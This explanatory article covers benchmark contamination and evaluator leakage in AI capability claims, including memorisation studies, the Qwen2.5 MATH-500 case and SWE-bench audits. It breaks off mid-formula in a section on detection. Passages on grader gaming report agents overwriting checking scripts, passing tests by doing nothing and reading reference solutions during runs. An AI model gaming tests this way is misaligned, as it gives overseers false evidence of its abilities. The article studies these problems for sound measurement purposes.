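# Evaluator leakage and benchmark contamination in claims of AI capability gain

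## What a claim of capability gain rests on

Benchmark contamination occurs when an AI system gets information about a test's answers other than by using the ability the test should measure. Evaluator leakage occurs when information about a hidden test passes from whoever scores a system to whoever is trying to improve it. Either one raises scores without a matching rise in ability. Most claims that an AI system has become more capable rest on a higher score, so either one can make such a claim false or exaggerated. Developers decide on releases partly by measured gains and tighten their safeguards when a measured ability crosses a threshold in their safety policies, while forecasters extrapolate from the same gains. Contamination or leakage therefore affects all of these judgements, and neither can be detected from the score alone.

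A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The tasks may be answering exam questions or fixing bugs in real software. A hidden test set is a set of tasks whose answers should be unknown to the system being tested and to anyone working on it.

### The improvement loop

Benchmark gains come from a loop. An improver, which may be an engineer, a program or an AI agent, and is sometimes the system being improved, proposes changes to the current system. Each changed version is a candidate. An evaluator scores the candidates. It consists of the tests and whatever turns a system's output into a number, whether a script, a judge model or a panel of people. A promotion decision then either replaces the current system with a candidate or keeps the current one, and the next round starts from there.

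A company runs this loop slowly when it tunes a model for months, tries each version on its internal tests and ships the best one. Automated loops run much faster. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran one for 200 rounds. In each round, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide the possible changes into two groups. The improver can update the parameters of the underlying model, or it can leave the model alone and rework the prompts, memory, tools and control code through which the model works on a task. Ren and colleagues call these parts together a scaffold, and many other researchers call them a harness. In the *Agent Plasticity* (2026) protocol, only the harness changes while the model stays frozen. An agent plays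 chess, Go, Hex and NetHack over repeated rounds and writes tools and strategy notes for itself. Later instances start with a fresh context but inherit the tools and notes, and the researchers track the gain on held-out evaluations at each checkpoint.

The improver practises on a development set, which is a set of tasks it may use freely. The hidden test should serve only to check the result. Most problems with measured gains start when practice and checking are not kept separate.

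### True gain and measured gain

Think of the tasks in a benchmark as a sample from some larger population, Q: five hundred bug reports, say, out of all the bug reports of that kind that a programmer might meet. For a system A and a task W, write s(A, W) for the score, a number between 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues define the performance of A as its average score over the whole population,

V(A) = E[s(A, W)], with W drawn from Q,

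and the true gain from replacing A with a candidate B is then V(B) − V(A). "A" stands for the complete system, so a new prompt counts as a change just as new model weights do. A promotion is false when the true gain is zero or negative, or when it falls short of some minimum that the evaluator fixed beforehand.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew a similar distinction in its February 2026 *New Report*, between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy even when there is too little evidence to conclude that they differ in generalized accuracy. People who quote benchmark scores are usually making a claim about generalized accuracy.

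Nobody can run a system on the whole population, though. What the evaluator gets is the measured gain, the difference between the two systems' average scores on the test tasks, and it breaks up as follows:

measured gain = true gain + leakage bias + sampling error.

Leakage bias is B's score minus the score it would have got had nothing leaked, averaged over the test tasks. If A also benefited from a leak, A's inflation is subtracted. Sampling error is the remainder, which comes from chance in which tasks ended up in the test and how the runs went. The evaluator observes only the left-hand side of the equation but wants to know the first term on the right.

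On a hidden test of 500 tasks, an old system might solve 300 (60%) and a new one 330 (66%), a measured gain of 6 percentage points. If the answers to 40 of the tasks had leaked into the new system's training data, it might solve 38 of those 40, compared with 24 without the leak. The leak would then account for 14 of the 30 extra passes, or 2.8 of the 6 points, leaving 3.2 for true gain and sampling error together. The 2.8 points equal the share of tasks that leaked (8%) multiplied by the rise in the pass rate on them (35 points, from 60% to 95%).

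Some of the remaining 3.2 points could be luck. Because both systems took the same tasks, we can estimate the uncertainty from the paired difference on each one: +1 if only the new system passes, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they agree. If the new system alone passes 60 tasks and the old one alone passes 30, the measured gain of 6 points has a standard error of about 1.9. That gain looks safe, at more than three standard errors from zero. Removing the 14 leaked passes, assuming the old system failed all of those tasks, leaves 46 against 30. The gain is then 3.2 points with a standard error of about 1.7, which is less than two standard errors from zero, so a leak of fewer than one task in twelve has made a doubtful result look solid.

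A bigger test does not reduce leakage bias. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, but leakage bias depends on the share of tasks that leaked. A test of 50,000 tasks with 8% of them leaked would still add 2.8 points, and the error bar around the wrong result would be very narrow. If the evaluator knew which 40 tasks had leaked, they could drop them and compare the systems on the other 460, but in practice the evaluator knows neither the 40 nor the 24.

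A leak can also hide progress. If both systems had memorised the 40 answers, both scores would be too high, but the inflation would cancel in the difference. If anything, the measured gain would be too small, because those tasks would leave almost no room for a real improvement to show.

Sampling error does little harm when it is equally likely to raise or lower a measured gain, but picking the candidate with the highest score favors errors that raise it. Suppose eight candidates are all exactly as good as the current system, and each measured gain has an independent error of 1.9 points. On average, the highest-scoring candidate will appear about 2.7 points better than the current system. Sun and colleagues call this within-round selection and list two other sources of false promotions. Repeated testing over many rounds creates more opportunities for a false promotion, and adaptive dependence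 arises when the improver designs later candidates using earlier results on the same tasks. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons account for selection and repetition, which would occur even with fresh tasks in every round, but not for adaptive dependence, where information about the hidden test reaches the improver and candidates begin to fit chance features of that sample of tasks. The resulting overestimate counts as leakage bias, even though nobody has seen the answers.

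### Five routes for contamination

The leak in the worked example was in the training data, where most people look first. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five types of contamination, ordered by the remedy each one survives. The paper counts prior access as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by a route other than the claimed capability. A chemistry model, for example, ought to have read chemistry textbooks.

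| Type | What reaches the system | What closes the route | Remedy that it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any form | Holding the test out; removing test items from training data | None |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | Control over where items come from; items that need several sources | Holding the test out |
| Temporal | The outcome that settles the item | Items on questions still open at the training cutoff | Control over sources, which all predate the outcome |
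| Distributional | The pattern that the items share | Altered or regenerated versions of the items | Writing new items after the cutoff |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test run | A clean, isolated test environment; review of transcripts | Every remedy on the training side |

Direct contamination is sometimes obvious. In an example from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), the researchers gave a base model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, problem 66 of HumanEval, a well-known set of short Python exercises. The model answered it and then continued with problems 67 to 70, in order. Under Angulo and colleagues' rule, a paraphrase or translation of a test item also counts as direct contamination, because holding the test out would have prevented it.

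One example of derivative contamination is a private clinical genomics benchmark built from published case reports. Its makers never released the questions, but ordinary web crawls include the case reports, so a model trained on those crawls can recall which gene a report linked to which disease.

Temporal contamination is a persistent problem when forecasting is tested on past events. A newly written question might ask which gene will turn out to cause a disease, using only evidence from before the discovery, but a model whose training data run past the discovery will remember the answer. Searching for overlapping text cannot detect this, because the question is new. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) applied its own test for the effect to 1,055 programming-contest problems with known release dates. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the signal appeared at each model's own training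 cutoff (p = 0.023 and p = 0.017) and at none of the other cutoffs tested. Contest problems are an impure example because they go online with the contest, so some of the exposure is direct. The results still show that the date of a test item relative to the model's cutoff can affect the score.

In distributional contamination, a model has met so many problems of one pattern that it can skip the reasoning, even though nothing about any single test item has leaked. Angulo and colleagues point to models that do well on newly written word problems but often fail when someone renames the people, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. This is the loosest of the five categories. Whether such a score is contaminated or just reflects a narrow skill depends on what the developer claimed, and Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes a question of construct validity (whether the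 test measures what it is meant to measure). Their procedure is to choose a set of harmless alterations before scoring and report how much the score changes.

Acquired contamination happens when an agent finds the answer during the test. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug may find the fix in the project's version history. In other cases, the agent finds the answer on the open web or breaks through a barrier to reach it. Hamin and Edelman call this solution contamination in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, and they found instances in the logs of NIST's own evaluations. Because it depends on what happens in each run, the makers of a benchmark cannot rule it out for everyone who later uses the benchmark.

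#### Does a private test set close only the direct route?

Angulo and colleagues' central claim is that keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. Part of this is true by definition, because they count a case as direct exactly when holding the test out would have prevented it. The claim that other kinds of contamination can still affect a private test could have turned out false, but the examples support it for derivative, temporal and distributional contamination, since a question can be secret while its source, its outcome or its template is public.

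The claim is slightly too strong for acquired contamination. An agent cannot download a test set that nobody has put online, so keeping the test set private blocks that channel for as long as the privacy lasts. The agent may still find a solution left in the test environment or look up source documents while it works.

Private test sets also tend to become less private over time. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, calls its main test set for commercial models "Semi-Private" because each evaluation sends the tasks to the model provider's servers. It requires providers to retain no data but still acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time". As a further defence, it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. In July 2026, NIST launched an evaluation programme that, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, keeps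 its datasets from developers to mitigate contamination of training data. This addresses direct contamination, but whether it addresses derivative contamination depends on whether the outside experts who contribute datasets build them from unpublished material.

Angulo and colleagues' taxonomy classifies leaks by whether answer information arrives through training or during the run and, if through training, by what it is about. Leaks through scores and promotion decisions fit neither branch well. An improver that sees how each candidate did on the hidden test learns something about that test, even though the tasks stay private and no agent looks anything up. Holding the test out does not prevent this, so by the taxonomy's own rule it cannot be direct contamination. If anything, this gap strengthens the warning about private test sets.

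The categories are also harder to apply than the table suggests. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders apply them to published system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. On the 29 documents that counted for the main comparison, weighted kappa for the five types (0 is agreement at chance level, 1 is perfect agreement) ranged from 0.00 to 0.33. The zeros were for derivative and distributional contamination. They mean little because few documents address either type, and the coders were mostly agreeing that a document didn't. The acquired type is a more serious problem because the coders repeatedly disagreed about whether it could apply to an evaluation at all.

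### Higher scores with no leak

A score can be inflated without contamination through grader gaming, in which the system exploits the scoring program without learning the answer or doing the task. Angulo and colleagues classify an intervention as contamination if it changed the information the system has about the answer, and as grader gaming if it changed what the scorer does with an answer already fixed. The two problems need different fixes. Isolating the agent can stop it from looking up the solution, but preventing grader gaming requires a better scorer.

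*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes the most thorough demonstration, in which a University of California, Berkeley team led by the doctoral student Hao Wang ran an exploit agent on eight prominent agent benchmarks. The project became public in April 2026. The agent scored 100% on five benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving a single task. A leaderboard that showed only scores would have ranked it at or near the top. The scores measure how open the benchmarks were to attack, not how often an ordinary model takes such shortcuts when asked to do the tasks.

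Some scoring faults let an agent pass without a deliberate attack. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that an agent could pass some tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents, by doing nothing, and others by listing every possible answer.

Grader gaming and contamination are different acts, so both can occur in the same run of a benchmark. An agent that overwrites the checking script is gaming the grader, since this teaches it nothing about the answer. If it reads the reference solution from a configuration file, it learns the answer, and that is acquired contamination. Testing the system on fresh tasks catches most leaks, but it doesn't catch grader gaming if the same faulty scorer marks those tasks. The system then gets undeserved passes on the fresh tasks too, and V(A) is itself wrong.

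A difference in harness can produce a gap as large as any leak, even when the test is sound and the model does not misbehave. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based game environments that come without instructions, and humans can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model on the same semi-private set. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every provider and in which the model must decide what to write down and carry forward. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. These are the best scores for each harness, and they come from different reasoning effort settings. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider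 Adapter harness. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0% respectively.

In Sun and colleagues' notation, A is the complete system, including the harness, so these scores belong to two different systems and each can be sound. The mistake is to subtract scores across harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which was scored on the Standard harness. That makes a gain of 92 points. With both models on the Standard harness, the gain is about 55 points (62.7% against 7.8%), which is still very large. Dividing the other 37 points between the model and the harness would require a score for Sol under the Provider Adapter as well.

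## Test items in a model's training data

Most benchmarks are public, and developers train language models on text from across the public web, so a model's training data may include test items later used to evaluate it. This can happen without anyone cheating, and developers who try to prevent it often fail.

### How a test item reaches the model

The makers of a new maths benchmark may publish each problem with a worked solution so that other researchers can use it. Some of those researchers copy the files into their own code repositories, and other people discuss the harder problems on forums, so the problems soon exist in many places that the makers don't control. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points to GitHub repositories that store problems next to their official solutions as a likely source of leaks into Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company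 Alibaba.

The answers to coding benchmarks are often public before the benchmarks exist. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, every task in the benchmark comes from an issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Programmers on those projects had already published the fixes. A model developer could delete every copy of the benchmark from the training data and still train the model on the answers.

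Web crawlers collect all these copies, and the developer then filters the results. Deduplication removes repeated passages, which reduces word-for-word memorisation, according to research reviewed in *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026). Decontamination removes documents that overlap with known test items. Both usually compare strings of text, so they tend to miss reworded or translated problems. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) cites 2023 experiments by Yang and colleagues in which paraphrased and translated items passed string filters and still let models overfit a benchmark.

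Developers also use existing models to write new training text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) note in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that this often involves deliberately rewording existing material at scale. If the writing model has memorised test items, it can reword them too, and the next model learns them from a document with no visible link to the benchmark. It is hard to know how often this happens at the largest developers, because they don't release their training data.

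The last stages of training are fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward strengthens whatever succeeded. The datasets are much smaller and more carefully chosen at this point, but test items still get in. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish everything they train on. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the reinforcement learning data, and ZebraLogic was one of the benchmarks on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since fixed the error. Spiesberger and colleagues add that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated, since only its openness made the discovery possible. (AI agents that build training sets can add test items too, which a later section covers.)

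### Why memorised answers raise scores

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each training pass over a document makes the model slightly more likely to predict that document's text. After enough passes over a document that contains a problem and its published solution, the solution becomes the most likely continuation of the problem, and the model can reproduce it without solving the problem.

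The number of copies of a test item needed to raise a score depends on the kind of test. On a multiple-choice question, the model only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability. On a question that requires a written solution, it has to recall hundreds of tokens in sequence. If it gets each token right with probability 0.99, it reproduces a 500-token solution without error less than 1% of the time, compared with about 95% of the time at 0.9999 per token. A small improvement in memorisation can therefore turn a wrong answer into a correct one, and scores can jump suddenly as copies accumulate.

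### What happens when researchers plant the test

Finding a test item in the training data doesn't show how much it raised the score. The model might have solved the problem anyway, or retained nothing from training on the item. To measure the effect, researchers have to train some models with the test items and others without them.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained dozens of small models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters. With 10 copies or fewer, they scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply to near the maximum.

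The higher scores did not reflect mathematical ability. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.04%, the same as for uncontaminated models. This happened even with models that had trained on 316 copies of the problems.

The effect also depended on several other things:

- **Model size.** The same number of copies helped larger models more, as measured by loss (how improbable a model finds the correct solution text). This fits the wider finding, reviewed by Gan and colleagues, that memorisation grows with scale.
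- **Fresh data.** Training for longer on new text diluted the contamination. For heavily contaminated models, the extra training made the loss on the test worse, even though it improved the loss of clean models.
- **Fine-tuning.** Practice on MATH's separate set of training problems lowered the test loss of models with fewer than 10 copies, made no difference at 10 and raised it above that, because it overwrote some of the memorised solutions.
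- **Sampling temperature.** This setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved scores at low contamination but cut them by a factor of up to 40 at high contamination, since one stray token can knock the model off the memorised path.

The threshold of 100 copies can't be assumed to hold for commercial models. The largest model in the study trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, and 100 copies of the test, at 1.4 million tokens each, made up about 2% of that. In a training run of 30 trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.0005%. This dilution should weaken the effect, but commercial models also memorise from far fewer repetitions. Experiments on models of up to 344 million parameters can't show which of these matters more. Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate that training with a single copy of the test gives a lower loss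 than unlimited training on clean data would. They extrapolated that result from a curve fitted to the same small models, and a single copy did not noticeably raise the scores.

*LeakScale* tests exposure later in a model's development, and its design rules out the possibility that the exposed items were easier. Singh generated 2,048 small programming tasks in which the model must choose one of four values to complete a database query or a Python function. The right value is arbitrarily paired with a key shown in the task, and nothing else in the task reveals it. A model that hasn't seen the pairing can only guess and will be right 25% of the time.

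Singh then trained two adapters (small sets of additional weights) for each model and domain, one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the remaining half. Every task therefore has a score from an adapter trained on its answer and a score from one that wasn't, and the average difference is the effect of exposure.

| Model and domain | Not exposed | Exposed | Effect (points) | Effect after rewording | Effect after renaming fields or tables |
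|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

All the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. The evidence that exposure caused the rise is very strong, but the effect sizes are hard to generalize. Each association appeared 64 times in training (32 times in each of two formats), and perfect recall would have added 75 points, so the models retained little. Singh also ran the adapters at reduced strength, with scale factors between 0.28 and 0.44, and different settings could have produced larger or smaller effects.

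Singh's effect survived rewording while Schaeffer and colleagues' vanished, most likely because the models had to remember different things. A long solution is tied to the exact words that lead into it, so a reworded problem no longer triggers it. Singh's models had to remember only a link between a key and a value, and the key stayed the same in every version of the task. Real benchmarks involve both kinds of memory. For example, a model that has learned that a certain bug needs a certain function name will probably still recall the name when someone rephrases the bug report.

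### Near-duplicates

Singh's reworded tasks were still the same tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues looked at training examples that pose a problem equivalent to a test item but are not copies of it. They call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item, and they call training on such examples soft contamination. One task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The Olmo 3 data contain a function that does the same thing with different code.

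To find such pairs, they compared benchmark items with all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, picked out the nearest matches, and another language model judged whether they were true duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. None of the standard decontamination methods they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

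They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. For each benchmark, they added a different benchmark from a roughly similar field as a control. MuSR consists of reasoning problems told as stories.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
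| MuSR | Semantic duplicates (three kinds) | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates (four kinds) | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |

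On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points on problems with no duplicates in its training data, because it had learned how MuSR problems work. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning an improvement that extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Dropping the duplicated items and rescoring the rest would not have revealed the contamination.

The description "shallow" is less well supported. The base model scored close to chance on MuSR's control, so a real improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the control score by almost 12 points, which looks more like the model getting better at Python. On ZebraLogic, they did not help and sometimes hurt performance.

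These fine-tuning sets contained little besides duplicates, so the team also tested a more realistic proportion. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given test item. They mixed duplicates of half of MuSR into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate and trained models on the mixture for ten passes. On the half of MuSR whose duplicates were left out, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher than the same model fine-tuned on clean data. The difference was 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the Olmo 3 difference arose because the version fine-tuned on clean data got worse.

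"Realistic" is a bit generous, because the team duplicated 125 items at once, so one training example in twenty resembled a single benchmark. The rate also comes from MBPP, whose exercises are so elementary that any large collection of code will include equivalents, whereas MuSR had no natural duplicates in the data they searched. The study therefore shows that soft contamination is common on one kind of benchmark and has a large effect on another, but it does not yet show both on the same benchmark. On the other hand, the search covered only 1% of the pre-training data, and closed developers probably use more reworded synthetic text than Olmo's did. Spiesberger and colleagues think that contamination accounts for some of the gains on these benchmarks, but they warn against concluding that the gains are illusory.

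### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

The best-known case of contamination distorting a claimed gain involves reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which many researchers were using in 2025 to improve models' mathematics. In the usual method, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the training makes the rewarded answers more probable. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried replacing the correct rewards with useless ones. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained an implausible 21.4 points on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. That was nearly three quarters of the 29.1 points it gained with correct rewards.

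The method didn't work on models from other families, such as Llama. Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Qwen2.5 might be so good at mathematics that almost any training brings the ability out, or its training data might have included the test problems.

To find out, they showed the models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems and gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of them. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. They then repeated the test on a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5. The Qwen model's completion rate fell to 0% and its rate of correct answers to 2%, about the same as Llama's. This pattern is very hard to explain unless the MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data.

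To test whether memory caused the gains on MATH-500, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions, which nobody could have published before, and ran the reinforcement learning again on expressions of 5 and 10 steps. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. With inverted rewards, given for wrong answers, performance collapsed. Wu and colleagues concluded that the MATH-500 gains came from recalling memorised answers.

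The chat template, the standard formatting that marks the user's and the model's turns, partly explains how random rewards could help a model recall test items. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 with the template than without it, and reinforcement learning largely brought its score back up to what it could already get without the template.

The other part is a quirk of the training algorithm, which limits how far an update can move the probability of a token. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with probability 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards push it about equally both ways. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so only the lower limit applies, and on average the token moves up. Random rewards therefore make the model do more of what it was already likely to do.

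Shao and colleagues had proposed this mechanism themselves, but they think it strengthens useful habits from pre-training, particularly Qwen's habit of reasoning in program code. Wu and colleagues think it strengthens memorised answers.

Others doubt both accounts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes a third position, that the quirk is too weak to matter and random rewards simply help strong models, including some outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects contamination for its own experiments because none of its datasets appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed training sources, but such a list can't rule out copies picked up in a web crawl. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides stronger evidence from models trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, which contain no problem to remember. The results differed sharply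 depending on whether a maths instruction came with the strings, and the pattern also held for Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that random rewards can bring out abilities as well as memorised material.

I think the evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500 is very strong, and the evidence that this explains the whole gain is moderate.

Random arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than novelty. Wu and colleagues had to use a graded reward for the arithmetic because the models almost never produced the exact decimal answer. *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open and reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5 came out. Whichever explanation is right, a gain on MATH-500 with this model is poor evidence that a new training method taught it anything.

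### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of progress in AI coding. It has 500 tasks that software engineers had checked for fairness. A model gets a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and its solution has to pass tests that it can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It gave two reasons, one a problem that lowers scores and the other a problem that raises them.

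OpenAI first noticed that a model had been exposed to test items when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, a Django task, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the parameter had been introduced around Django 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach each time. A judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

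GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a snippet of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the file, the method and a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix from its ID number alone. This proves that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI didn't publish how many or estimate how many points the exposure added to their scores.

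The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the task description. The remaining 5.1% had other faults. These faults make scores too low and are not a form of contamination.

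The two problems make each other worse. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that had never seen the fixes and failed all of these tasks would score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Above 84%, a model gains mainly by supplying details that the tasks don't specify, which is easiest if it remembers them from training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because about 30% of the tasks were broken, not because models had seen them in training.

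### When earlier exposure is harmless

A document in the training data that matches a test item is a reason to investigate a model's score but not enough to dismiss it, because exposure may not change the score. Schaeffer and colleagues' models scored almost no higher with up to 10 copies of the test in their training data, and a capable model may solve a problem just as reliably whether or not it has seen the problem before.

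Exposure can also raise a score legitimately, as when a chemistry model was trained on chemistry textbooks. The same is true of the MBPP exercise about flattening a list. Programmers learn to do this from examples, and a user who needs the function won't mind that the model was trained on similar code.

Spiesberger and colleagues take up a more general version of this objection. Perhaps developers no longer need models that cope with unfamiliar problems, because they can train on every common kind of task until none of them is unfamiliar. This seems a reasonable way to build a useful product, but it changes what a benchmark score means. A high score is then evidence that the model handles tasks like those in its training data, but much weaker evidence of how it would do in new research or an unusual codebase. The score becomes misleading when someone cites it as evidence that the model can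 cope with unfamiliar problems.

### Contamination that two models share

People sometimes argue that contamination matters little for comparisons, because every model has read the same web. This would be true if every model benefited equally. Suppose that a share *p* of the test has leaked to both models, and that the leak raises model A's pass rate on those tasks by *a* and model B's by *b*. The measured gain from A to B is then wrong by

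*p* × (*b* − *a*).

If 100 of 500 tasks have leaked, and the leak raises a small model's pass rate on those tasks by 10 points and a large model's by 35, the large model's overall lead is 5 points too big. Larger models tend to memorise more from the same copies, so comparisons between model sizes are especially prone to this error.

The two models may even share all of their pre-training. The versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after reinforcement learning, for example, were pre-trained on the same web pages. Reinforcement learning made the model produce what it had memorised more readily, so *b* was larger than *a* despite the identical exposure.

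Contamination can also hide a real improvement, which could lead a developer who looks only at the benchmark to discard the better model. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their contaminated models on MATH's training problems, the models' loss on altered versions of the test problems fell in 14 of 17 conditions, a sign that they were learning some mathematics. But the heavily contaminated models got worse on the original test, because they were forgetting the answers faster than they were learning to work them out.

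## Detecting test items in a model's training data

Researchers can correct a score for contamination only if they can find the contamination, and how likely they are to find it depends on what access the developer gives them. They can search for test items directly if they have the training corpus. If they have the model's token probabilities, they can check whether test items have suspiciously high probabilities. Most people outside the developer can only send prompts to the model and read the replies.

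### Searching the corpus

The usual search looks for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A filter with n = 8 flags any training document that shares eight consecutive words with a test item. Suppose one test item reads:

> A bakery sells 36 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does it sell that day?

A worksheet in the training data contains this problem:

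> Before noon a baker sold three dozen loaves. After lunch she sold half that number. What was her total for the day?

The answer to both is 54, and a model that has memorised one can more easily solve the other. But the two texts have no two consecutive words in common, so the worksheet passes the filter.

N-gram search also raises false alarms. SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, takes its passages from Wikipedia, so almost any training corpus will match it, even one that contains none of the questions. The results also depend on the n-gram length and how the text is cleaned. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) points out that OpenAI's analysis of GPT-3's training data and a later study of C4, a large collection of web text, differed in both, so their figures are not directly comparable.

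An embedding search would probably find the baker problem, because it compares meanings. It would also return many harmless problems about bakeries, so someone has to check the matches. Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to do this for Olmo 3. Only the developer can run either search on a closed model's training data, so everyone else has to trust the result.

### Token probabilities of a single text

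Membership inference estimates whether a text was in a model's training data, using the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens. Anyone can compute all of these probabilities if the model's weights are public, and a few commercial services also report some of them. The simplest method averages the log-probabilities of all the tokens and classifies the text as training data if the average is high.

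Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the least probable tokens. An unseen text tends to contain a few words that the model gave very low probabilities, while a text from the training data has fewer of them. Their score for a text x is

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

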